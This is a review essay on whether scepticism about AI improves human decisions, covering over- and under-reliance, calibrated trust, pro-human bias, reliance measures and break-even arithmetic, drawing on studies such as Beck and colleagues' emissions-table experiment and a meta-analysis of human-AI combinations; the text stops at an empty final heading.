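# Does scepticism about AI improve how people use it? Evidence on pro-human bias and calibrated trust

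## What scepticism, calibrated trust and pro-human bias mean

Research on human reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) examines how people use AI advice when they make the final decision. AI advice means any answer, label or recommendation from an AI system, whether a chatbot, a diagnostic tool or a program that reads documents. Some of this advice is wrong, so people can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. Many people doubt the competence of AI in general, and researchers have asked whether that doubt protects them. The answer depends largely on whether people doubt the wrong answers or all answers equally. Researchers often blur this difference by using words such as trust, scepticism and reliance loosely.

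In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to review suggested figures for ten tables each. The tables came from company reports and showed greenhouse gas emissions by type and year. Above each one was a question such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's value chain, such as business travel.) Workers clicked "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions, imitating errors that language models had made on such tables, so they knew which ones were wrong. A worker could accept or reject a suggestion that was either right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

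| | Reviewer accepts the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice is right | Right answer kept | Under-reliance |
| AI advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Error caught |

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. They are measured as the share of wrong suggestions that people accept and the share of right suggestions that they reject. Beck and colleagues compute the same two rates but name them from the editor's point of view, calling over-reliance "undercorrection" and under-reliance "overcorrection".

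Participants made both mistakes in a single session. They caught 82% of the suggestions with garbled digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong emissions category. They caught only 31% of those that broke one of the accounting rules, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. The suggestion for a BlackBerry table was right, but recognising this required some knowledge of two competing ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of the answers were correct. More doubt would have helped participants catch the broken rules, but it would also have led more of them to reject the correct BlackBerry suggestion.

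Engineers had names for these failures long before chatbots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately and disuse when they reject its capabilities. They add that treating reliance as all or nothing is a simplification, because it is often a matter of degree. The table above makes the same simplification. It also doesn't show what happens after someone rejects an answer. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, but a reviewer who rejects a wrong figure in the emissions tables still has to find the correct figure.

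### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people who receive plausible but false information from AI, and separates three concepts that such studies tend to merge. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against other evidence, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is the effect of the advice on what the person decides.

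Scepticism, verification and reliance can easily occur without one another. A reviewer may suspect the figure of 533 but click "correct" without checking it because she has forty more tables to finish before lunch. She is sceptical but still relies on the AI. Another reviewer finds the figure in the right row and column but overlooks the rule at the bottom of the screen that disqualifies it. He has verified the figure and still over-relies. A third rejects the figure without looking at the table because she thinks AI is bad with numbers. If the figure is wrong, she gets credit for catching the error.

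Her kind of doubt needs its own term. General scepticism is a standing attitude to AI that applies equally to every answer. Doubt about a particular answer needs a trigger, and Blanchard and colleagues describe two. Something in the response may look wrong, such as an inconsistency or a clash with what the person already knows. Or the answer may contain a type of content that the person knows to be error-prone, such as citations or policy terms. Either trigger gives the person a reason to check that answer before others, which general scepticism does not.

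Few researchers observe the steps separately. All 18 studies in the table that Blanchard and colleagues compiled examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When a warning makes people accept less advice, researchers usually infer that the warning made them more sceptical. That may be true, but people may also accept less advice because they have started to check it or because they want to be done with the tool.

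Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. But Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time, to reduce their workload, or out of curiosity about what it can do. A clerk may also have to use software they think poorly of. Reported trust is therefore weak evidence of what people do with a system's advice.

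### Why calibrated trust is not half-trust

Calibrated trust means trusting an AI to the degree that matches how often it is right on the kind of task at hand. That degree can be very high or zero, and need not be moderate. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a person who trusts it halfway is badly miscalibrated, because calibrated trust in it would be nearly complete. A system that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions does no better than a coin toss, so calibrated trust gives its answers no weight.

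Calibration in this sense is also a much weaker achievement than it sounds. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and three reviewers know this exact figure but share nothing else.

| What the reviewer does | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 answers picked at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |
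| Accepts 80 answers, mostly the right ones | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92 |

The reviewer who picks at random accepts advice at the rate at which it is right, but does worse than the reviewer who accepts all of it. The reviewer with 92 correct answers has discrimination, the ability to tell right AI advice from wrong advice case by case, which a reviewer cannot get from the 80% figure alone.

Knowing how accurate the AI is on each kind of task can close part of the gap. Suppose that 60 of the 100 questions are simple look-ups, of which the AI gets 57 right, and 40 depend on accounting rules, of which it gets 23 right. The overall rate is still 80%, and a reviewer who knows only that figure has no reason to check one answer before another. If she also knows the split, she will spend her time on the 40 rule questions, where 17 of the 20 errors lie. This is why the definition includes the kind of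 task at hand.

A laboratory experiment came close to the 80% case. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people each sort 216 images into two categories, once alone and once with mock AI advice. The experiment mainly tested an instruction to stay sceptical, which showed no benefit. Over the whole session, the advice was right in just under 80% of trials, and participants accepted it in 77%. Although these overall rates were close, participants accepted 45% of the wrong advice and rejected 14% of the right advice.

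From the published counts, we can calculate that participants sorted about 66% of the images correctly when working alone and 79.3% with advice, while the advice itself was right in 79.7% of cases. The advice helped them a good deal, but as a group they would have done as well by accepting all of it. Its quality fell and recovered during the session, which made it harder to form a stable estimate of its accuracy. A real system with visible patterns in its performance might be easier to judge.

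### One scale or two

Researchers disagree about whether trust and distrust are opposites. On the one-dimensional view, they are two ends of a single scale, so more of one means less of the other. This fits the older picture of misuse on one side and disuse on the other, and most researchers measure trust this way. Peters and Scharlau cite a review in which only 14% of studies of appropriate trust in AI considered distrust.

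The two-dimensional view comes from organisational research, where Lewicki and colleagues proposed in 1998 that trust and distrust are related but separate. Peters and Scharlau apply it to AI. They define trust as willingness to rely on the AI in a situation of risk and uncertainty because one expects it to help. Distrust is hesitance to rely on it, and includes wariness and vigilance. On this account, both can be high at once. For example, a lawyer may use a chatbot for every first draft because it saves her hours, but still look up every case it cites.

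Their main argument is that a single trust rating can't distinguish someone who has learned where a system is strong and where it fails from someone who relies on it without knowing either. Both may report high trust, but a separate question about distrust might tell them apart.

A defender of the single scale can answer that it also explains the lawyer's conduct. She may trust the chatbot highly for prose and little for citations, which is one scale applied to two tasks. Or she may trust it fairly well for both and check the citations because a false one could lose her the case. The ratings in the experiment do not settle the point. Participants rated trust and distrust on separate seven-point scales at five moments, and after the quality of the advice declined, reported trust rose while reported distrust fell. That result fits a single scale, but it also fits the two-dimensional model,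 under which high trust usually goes with low distrust. Distrust, like trust, may or may not have good grounds. In practice, the two-dimensional model is useful as a reminder that people can rely on a tool and still watch it closely.

### What counts as pro-human bias

Pro-human bias has no settled technical meaning. In the sense that matters for decisions, people show it when they rate or weight human judgement above AI judgement by more than the difference in accuracy warrants. Preferring human judgement is not biased where people are more accurate than the AI. Wanting a human judge or doctor for reasons of accountability is not biased either, unless it comes with a mistaken belief that the human is more accurate.

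Pro-human bias overlaps with several related ideas, which a hypothetical example can help distinguish. An AI judges 80% of a set of cases correctly, and the average person judges 65% correctly. Anna, Ben and Carla all reject the AI's advice. Anna believes the average person gets 85% right. Ben estimates people's accuracy fairly but thinks the AI gets only half the cases right, because he saw it make a bad mistake last week. Carla is accurate about the AI and other people, but she believes she gets 90% right when she is actually average.

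Ben is a classic case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms, particularly after seeing them err, even when they outperform people. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. Anna's error resembles what Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, call human favouritism. In their study, people rated advertising texts higher when they learned that a human expert had written them, but not lower when they learned that an AI had been involved. Either error produces a pro-human bias, Anna's by raising her opinion of human work and Ben's by lowering his opinion of the algorithm's. Carla is simply overconfident. She would probably ignore a colleague's advice just as readily, so lessons about AI would help her little.

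Researchers can measure separately whether people think the average human outperforms an AI and whether they think they do so themselves. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment on detecting deception in which participants answered both questions. Participants who held either belief more strongly tended to depart further from the AI's scores, with correlations of 0.29 for the average human and 0.34 for oneself. These correlations are modest and do not show that the beliefs caused the departures. Both beliefs were also stronger in a low-accuracy condition than in a high-accuracy one, so they partly reflected the facts. A low opinion of an AI is therefore not by itself evidence of bias.

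The closest thing to an established usage of "pro-human bias" comes from literary studies. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measure what they call "pro-human attribution bias" by swapping the labels on passages. Human readers chose an AI-written passage 13.7 percentage points more often when its label named a human author than when it named the AI. Because the words stayed the same, only the label can explain the shift. But the readers were judging which passage better matched a literary style, which has few objective standards, so the result cannot show that the preference made their answers less accurate. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) applies the term human favouritism more broadly, to people who had seen no output from a system but called human control essential to their trust in it, though some of them may simply have wanted someone to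 be accountable.

### How researchers measure reliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) examined 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of the final decision. Accuracy matters most in the end, but it rises whenever the AI improves, even if the people using it have stopped thinking.

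The acceptance rate, or agreement fraction, is the share of all decisions that match the advice. It does not separate right advice from wrong, and it includes every case in which the person would have given the same answer without advice. The switch fraction addresses the second problem by having the person answer before seeing the advice, then measuring how often they change to the AI's answer when the two disagree. Peters and Scharlau recorded such changes in 74% of disagreements when the advice was right and 35% when it was wrong. (Their published table has the "yes" and "no" columns reversed; the article's text and the other counts fit only this reading.) The overall switch fraction, 61%, hides this difference. Some of the changes would also have happened without advice, because the two sessions were at least a day apart and people do not always sort ambiguous images the same way twice.

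About ten of the 22 experiments used a pair of measures that depend on whether the person or the AI was right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. In the image experiment, relative AI reliance was 74% and relative self-reliance was 65%. Both measures require people to answer first without help, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. However, anyone who starts by asking a chatbot a question sees its advice before forming a view.

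For numerical estimates, researchers measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The measure is useful because it shows how much people rely on advice, not just whether they do. However, it is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and a weight of 0.5 may be too much or too little, depending on how good the advice was.

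Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the ability to tell cases apart from the general readiness to say yes. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts, and let z convert a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

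A d′ of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often, as the reviewer who picks at random does. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting it. General doubt about the AI should raise c, while knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong should raise d′.

The meaning of a reported d′ depends on what the person had to tell apart. Peters and Scharlau measured how well people sorted images, not how well they spotted wrong advice. Average d′ rose from 0.95 without advice to 1.83 with it, but people could achieve such a rise by blindly following a good adviser. Peters and Scharlau therefore also calculated d′ separately for cases where the advice was right (2.46) and where it was wrong (0.28). If people had relied on the advice appropriately, their d′ with wrong advice would have stayed near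 the unaided 0.95. Even a d′ for telling right advice from wrong does not show how people did it, because a person may reject a wrong label after noticing the AI's weakness or because she could see the answer for herself.

If accepting the advice counts as a "yes", the pooled counts from the same experiment give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −0.5. Suppose these people became more doubtful of all the advice, raising c to zero, but no better at telling good advice from bad. They would then accept 72% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice. Over-reliance would fall from 45% to 28%, but under-reliance would double from 14% to 28%. Because four-fifths of the advice was right, the share of their answers that were correct would drop from 79% to 72%.

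## Theory: when a mistaken belief about AI can improve decisions

Whether general doubt improves decisions depends on how often the AI is right and on which answers people stop accepting. For a task with two possible answers, simple arithmetic is enough to work out when doubt helps and when a false belief about an AI could be useful.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a person has to judge whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake, with AI advice on each one. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its right advice that she accepts, and b the share of its wrong advice that she accepts. She reaches the right answer when the AI is right and she accepts its advice, which happens in p·a of all cases. She also reaches it when the AI is wrong and she rejects the advice, which happens in (1 − p)·(1 − b) of them. So

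accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

If she accepted all the advice, a and b would both be 1 and her accuracy would equal p. Rejecting right advice lowers her accuracy from that level, and rejecting wrong advice raises it.

General doubt lowers both a and b. The fall in a costs her accuracy in proportion to p, and the fall in b gains her accuracy in proportion to 1 − p. Doubt therefore helps only if

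(1 − p) × fall in b > p × fall in a

Suppose doubt lowers a from 0.95 to 0.85 and b from 0.70 to 0.50. This is a fairly favourable case for doubt, because acceptance of wrong advice falls twice as far as acceptance of right advice. The table compares it with checking that leaves a at 0.95 and lowers b from 0.70 to 0.40.

| AI's accuracy (p) | Before (a = 0.95, b = 0.70) | With general doubt (0.85, 0.50) | With checking (0.95, 0.40) |
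|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| 66.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 82% | 78% | 88% |
| 95% | 91.8% | 83.3% | 93.3% |

Doubt raises the accuracy of users' decisions by five percentage points when the AI is right 50% of the time and lowers it by four when the AI is right 80% of the time. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, doubt has no net effect at p = 2/3, where the gain from cases the AI gets wrong, 0.20 × (1 − p), equals the loss from cases it gets right, 0.10 × p.

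Accuracy treats all errors alike, which is often unreasonable. To allow for their costs, multiply each side of the condition by the cost of the error concerned:

(1 − p) × fall in b × cost of accepting wrong advice > p × fall in a × cost of rejecting right advice

If the AI is right 80% of the time, the doubt in the example helps when accepting wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice. If it does ten times as much harm, doubt helps as long as the AI is right less than about 95% of the time.

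In cancer screening, doctors have good reason to be more doubtful of an AI's all-clears than of its alarms, and they can do this without a low opinion of the AI. Accepting a false all-clear leaves a tumour untreated, while rejecting a correct one leads to an unnecessary follow-up. General scepticism makes doctors more likely to reject all-clears, but also more likely to reject correct alarms and so leave tumours untreated.

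Open-ended work changes the calculation again, because someone who rejects an answer must produce another. If her own answer would be right 60% of the time whatever the AI had said, she corrects only some of the wrong answers she rejects, but she also still gets some questions right after rejecting a correct answer. At p = 0.8, this reduces the loss from doubt from four points to just under one.

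### Raising the threshold or telling answers apart

In the table, general doubt mostly raises the threshold for accepting advice (the response criterion), while checking improves discrimination, raising d′ from about 1.1 to 1.9. Whether a higher threshold helps depends on p, but the better discrimination in the last column helps at every level of p. The formula leaves out the time spent checking.

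A rise in accuracy does not show which of the two has happened. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. These participants accepted more of the right advice (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8% against 41.9%). With these rates, the formula gives an accuracy gain of about two percentage points, which matches the observed gain, although that gain was not statistically significant. The extra display had made people more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI had been right less than about 55% of the time, the same change would have lowered their accuracy.

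Mishra and colleagues adopt the term "blind-adherence paradox" for such gains. The same caution applies to scepticism. If a warning improves decisions in an experiment with a poor AI, people may still have learned nothing about which answers are wrong, and the same warning could make decisions worse with a better AI.

Doubt that applies equally to right and wrong advice makes people less likely to switch to the AI's answer. In a two-option task, this helps people who are more accurate than the AI and hurts people who are less accurate. Doubt can change a decision only when the person and the AI disagree. Exactly one of them is then right, so whichever is more accurate overall is right in most of the disagreements.

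*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on skin lesions, deepfakes, news headlines and other two-option problems. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people disagreed with it in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, people usually kept their own answer. They switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong.

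The high rejection rate for wrong advice makes people's judgement look better than it was, because they also rejected most of the AI's correct advice. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all decisions, compared with 13% for those in which it was wrong. By keeping their first answers as often as they did, people avoided about ten errors per 100 decisions but made about fourteen that the AI's advice would have corrected. On these pooled averages, they would have done better to accept the AI's advice in every disagreement.

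The average combines tasks with very different results. In one dataset, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%, and Berger and colleagues calculate that simply accepting more advice would have helped people a great deal. In another, people classified the sentiment of book reviews with 88% accuracy and the AI with 84%. They were already close to neutral about accepting advice, so they could gain much only by getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

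Scepticism also helps little where wrong advice rarely misleads people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams of people and AI systems answering questions. The advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, while they missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. The two rates have different denominators, but extra scepticism could prevent at most the 1.7%.

### When one error offsets another

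If a person weighs the evidence correctly and bears the full consequences of her decisions, a false belief about the AI cannot improve her results on average. It can help only if something else already distorts her decisions.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, which is odds of four to one, and its fluent answers lead every reader to double their odds that it is right. A reader who knows the AI's true accuracy ends up at eight to one, or 89%, and is overconfident. Another reader wrongly believes that the AI is right only two times in three, so she starts at two to one and ends up at four to one, the correct odds. Her underestimate of the AI's accuracy cancels out her mistake of treating fluency as evidence that an answer is right.

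This is the clearest case for useful inaccuracy, but it is fragile because the false belief has to be the right size and the other error has to stay constant. If the developer changes the style of the answers, or the reader gets used to it, her false belief will make her reject too much. Even when the two errors cancel, she is equally confident in every answer, so the cancellation doesn't help her find the wrong ones.

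In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) deliberately produced an offset of this kind, but in the opposite direction to scepticism. They gave people two-option questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments and the income of people in census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own marker. In the first round, the confidence displayed with the advice was roughly accurate, yet people changed their responses only about half the time.

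The researchers used these responses to train a model of how people react to advice, then searched for the display that would make the final answers most accurate. This display moved the marker away from the uncertain middle of the scale, so the advice looked more certain than it should have, but it never changed which answer the advice favoured. New participants saw either the unaltered or the exaggerated version, and accuracy was higher with the exaggerated one on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who did two of the tasks, the average gain was 5.2 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant once the researchers combined the British and American data.

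The likely reason is that people had been giving the advice too little weight. On the painting task, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people working alone were right 64% of the time, so exaggerating the AI's confidence pushed them towards the better source. The gains were larger on the two tasks with the more accurate advice, as the formula predicts. Understating the AI's confidence would probably have led people to give the advice even less weight.

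In their theoretical analysis, Vodrahalli and colleagues show that either overstating or understating the confidence of advice can be the best correction, depending on how people misjudge the advice and themselves. The offsetting argument therefore does not favour doubt in general. Their evidence is also a limited guide to beliefs about AI. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, and the display changed how confident each answer looked but gave no information about the system's general competence. The study was too short to show whether people would learn to discount advice that was presented with too much confidence. The researchers accept that the method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

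### Low expectations and the effort to check

Another argument for useful doubt concerns effort. People who expect an AI to be wrong have more reason to check it, so a low opinion might keep them working when an accurate one would let them coast. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, provide a mathematical model in which this can happen. (Other researchers have approached the same question by giving recruiters better or worse AI.)

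In the model, a worker decides whether to do a task herself or delegate it to an AI, and how much effort s to put into checking the AI's output. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. When she delegates, the probability of a correct result is

p_a + (1 − p_a) · φ(s) · p_w

where p_a is the AI's accuracy, p_w is her own accuracy and φ(s) is the chance that her checking detects an error if there is one. More effort raises φ(s), but checking has a cost. She weighs the benefit of a correct result and the loss from a wrong one against the cost of her own work, and picks whatever suits her best. Her employer usually has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the cost of her effort, so the choice that is best for her may be bad for the employer.

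The benefit of checking is proportional to 1 − p_a, the share of AI answers that are wrong, but the worker acts on the share she believes to be wrong. If the AI is right 65% of the time and she thinks it is right 60% of the time, she expects 40 errors in 100 answers instead of 35, so she overestimates the benefit of checking by a seventh. But the same belief makes delegation less attractive, and she may stop using the AI altogether.

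The outcome depends on the worker. The next table uses the model's default values, with an AI that is right 65% of the time and workers who are right 75% of the time on their own. The three workers are hypothetical and differ only in how well they check and how burdensome they find doing the task by hand.

| Worker | If she believes the true figure, 65% | If she believes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor checker, finds manual work costly | Delegates without checking: 65% correct | Works by hand: 75% correct |
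| Very good checker, finds manual work easy | Delegates and checks: 81% correct | Delegates and checks harder: 82% correct |
| Good checker, finds manual work easy | Delegates and checks: 80% correct | Works by hand: 75% correct |

The same small mistake about the AI gives the poor checker (verification reliability 0.1, execution efficiency 0.6) ten more correct results in 100, the very good checker (1 and 0.9) about one more, and the good checker (0.8 and 0.9) five fewer. The effects differ this much because workers in the model switch abruptly between doing a task themselves and handing it over entirely.

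Huang and colleagues examine these effects across the whole range of abilities. When workers overestimate the AI, putting it at 70% instead of 65%, more of them delegate too readily, and the AI makes results worse for the employer in more combinations of abilities. When they underestimate it, more of them work by hand, which shrinks both the range in which the AI does harm and the range in which it does good. In this model, underestimation therefore reduces the AI's benefits as well as its harms, so it is not a general improvement.

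The gains in the table are another case of one distortion offsetting another. The poor checker who delegates everything is acting in her own interest, because she saves effort and the employer bears most of the damage. A false belief happens to push her back towards what the employer wants. The employer could address the problem more directly by rewarding checks. In the model, such a reward makes verified delegation more common and narrows the range of abilities for which AI lowers quality, without relying on a false belief.

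The model's default values also favour doubt, because they make the AI less accurate than the workers. The model has little empirical support so far. The researchers show how to estimate its quantities using data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. A case counted as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. The clinician got 17 cases right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15. The researchers present this as a demonstration of method, and differences of one to three cases are too small to test the theory.

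### What 106 experiments found

If the theory is right, people with the final say should improve the results of an AI that is less accurate than they are and make the results of a more accurate AI worse, unless they are good at spotting its errors. The best available test is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

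Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems studied, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

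These results fit the theory, and over-reliance alone cannot explain the second. Someone who accepts every complete answer from an AI does exactly as well as the AI. A human-AI combination does worse than the AI only when people overturn right answers more often than they correct wrong ones.

One experiment in the collection shows both outcomes, using the same design, the same pool of participants and AI systems of equal accuracy. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Compared with the AI alone, people's overrides therefore lowered accuracy by four percentage points on the reviews and raised it by 17 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also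 better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

But the meta-analysis did not record how sceptical participants were, so it cannot show that doubt caused the losses. People also overturn right answers because they overrate themselves, misunderstand the advice or stop paying attention. The results varied widely between experiments, and the comparison between stronger and weaker AI was not randomised. *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), notes that the overall loss did not appear when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

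Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. An update by the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them included in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it drops to 0.20 without eight outliers. The shortfall therefore also appears with generative AI, though its size is uncertain.

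### Doubt learned on an older model

People may keep their opinion of AI after the system they based it on has been replaced. In the first worked example, each ten-point rise in the AI's accuracy reduces the net benefit of doubt by three points, because there is more right advice to reject by mistake and less wrong advice to catch. A habit of doubt that adds five points when the AI is right half the time subtracts four when it is right 80% of the time and more than eight at 95%.

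Telling right advice from wrong may also get harder as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people alone. They found that part of the success probably came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy works only as long as people know things that the model does not, and Recchia and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as models improve. Checking also has to be more precise when errors are rare. In the bottom row of the first table, the person who checks gets 93.3% right, less than the 95% she would get by accepting everything. She catches 60% of the wrong advice but also rejects 5% of the right advice, and there is now far more right advice to reject. To match the 95% without catching more errors, she would have to accept about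 97% of the right advice.

Underestimating an AI can improve results while the AI remains less accurate than the person using it. Take a worker in Huang and colleagues' model who is right 75% of the time, is very poor at checking the AI's work and finds manual work fairly easy. If the AI is right 65% of the time, she does the task herself. If it improves to 70% and she knows it, she finds it worthwhile to delegate the task without checking the output, and her accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. Had she still believed the AI was at 65%, she would have kept doing the task herself and stayed at 75%. But if the AI reaches 80%, the same belief leaves her with five fewer correct answers per 100 than delegating would, and at 90% it leaves her with fifteen fewer.

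*AutoAnalysis* is an example of how much can change in two years. The team's 2024 meta-analysis was a conventional review, in which people searched for papers, read them and copied the figures by hand. For the October 2026 version, AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the papers that passed and extracted the numbers. An auditing agent from a different model family checked the figures from a random sample of 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers warn that this does not establish accuracy, because different models can make the same mistakes and their own human checks were small. Even so, someone who decided in 2023 never to let a chatbot copy numbers from a paper would have good reason to test that rule again. The auditor disagreed more often about which papers to include, on 10% of the screening decisions it reviewed, mostly in borderline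 cases, so those decisions are probably the best place for a researcher with limited time to start checking.

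## Studies of attitudes and self-knowledge: who does better with AI

The clearest evidence that sceptical people do better with AI comes from the study in which Beck and colleagues gave online workers emissions tables. A week before the task, some of the workers answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, each on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged each worker's answers and divided the workers into four groups, from least to most favourable. The two less favourable groups judged the AI's figures more accurately than the two more favourable ones. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions, which more than made up for rejecting more correct ones.

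The link between attitudes and accuracy remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent on the task and the experimental conditions. Its size is harder to judge because the preprint shows the differences between the attitude groups in charts and gives no figures for them in the text.

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in April 2026. Beck and colleagues kept their main conclusion in the new abstract, including the claim that attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors did. They now disclose that only a subset of participants completed the attitude survey, and they no longer accuse people who favour automation of "dangerous overreliance". But they don't mention in either abstract that the sceptics rejected more of the correct suggestions, or that most of the suggestions used to score people were wrong.

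### An AI that was right 43% of the time

Only the last seven of the ten tables counted towards the results, and the supposed AI's suggestions were wrong on four of those seven. Participants averaged about 67%. Clicking "incorrect" on every table would have scored 57%, and clicking "correct" on every table would have scored 43%.

We can apply the break-even condition to these numbers. Suppose one worker rejects both right and wrong suggestions at rates ten percentage points higher than her colleague's. She is no better at spotting errors, but with this AI she scores about 1.4 points higher. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the same habit would lower her score by six points. The more selective doubt in the earlier worked example would add about seven points here. So the sceptics could have scored higher without any special ability to tell which figures were wrong.

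Extra rejections did not always help, even with so poor an AI. In another part of the experiment, a randomly chosen half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These people rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a regression found no difference, although the abstracts present the drop in rejections as a drawback of the extra effort. For accuracy to hold steady, at least half of the rejections that the requirement prevented must have been mistaken. People probably gave up the rejections they were least sure of, so we cannot judge from this how good the sceptics' additional rejections were.

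The other two experimental changes had no clear effect. For some participants, the AI's first three suggestions were all wrong, and it was right 30% of the time over the whole session. For the others, the first three were all right, and it was right 60% of the time. The two groups judged the remaining seven tables in much the same way. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either arrived with beliefs too firm for three examples to change or judged each table separately. Many may also have missed the early errors and so had no reason to become more suspicious.

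The researchers also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. This did not improve accuracy, but the incentive was weak, with an expected value of about 7.5 pence for an average participant on top of a £1.95 fee. The result is therefore weak evidence of what people do when a mistake could lose them a client.

### Why sceptics might have done better anyway

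Beck and colleagues measured attitudes before the task, so doing well on the tables cannot have made people sceptical. However, they did not assign attitudes at random, and people who dislike AI may also be more careful, better with figures or more familiar with AI's mistakes, any of which could make them more accurate. Age, sex and ethnicity are poor substitutes for measures of these traits. Time on the task might capture some carefulness, but the link between attitudes and accuracy remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

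Two missing comparisons make the result harder to interpret. No group read the tables without suggestions, so the sceptics may have been better at reading emissions tables. Every suggestion also came with the words "according to the AI", so we cannot tell people who doubt AI from people who would question a figure from any source.

The sceptics' advantage may also partly reflect who took part. Of the 3,187 people who completed the attitude survey, only 1,230 did the task. The researchers filled the remaining places with 1,554 people whose attitudes they had not measured, and these newcomers performed about as well as the groups that liked AI most. If their attitudes had been as mixed as those of the surveyed workers, and nothing else differed, we would expect their accuracy to fall between that of the most sceptical and most favourable groups. The newcomers may have been unusually favourable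 to AI, or the sceptics who came back a week after the survey may have been unusually conscientious. In the second case, part of the sceptics' advantage had nothing to do with scepticism.

A manager choosing people to review the output of an equally poor AI could benefit from picking sceptics, whatever the reason for their accuracy, but one who wants to make existing staff more sceptical needs evidence that scepticism itself causes the improvement. If sceptics did well because they read tables carefully, persuading a careless reader that AI is unreliable would only make him reject more figures, including correct ones. Beck and colleagues advise choosing reviewers with a range of attitudes, rather than only sceptics.

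### Doubting oneself instead of the AI

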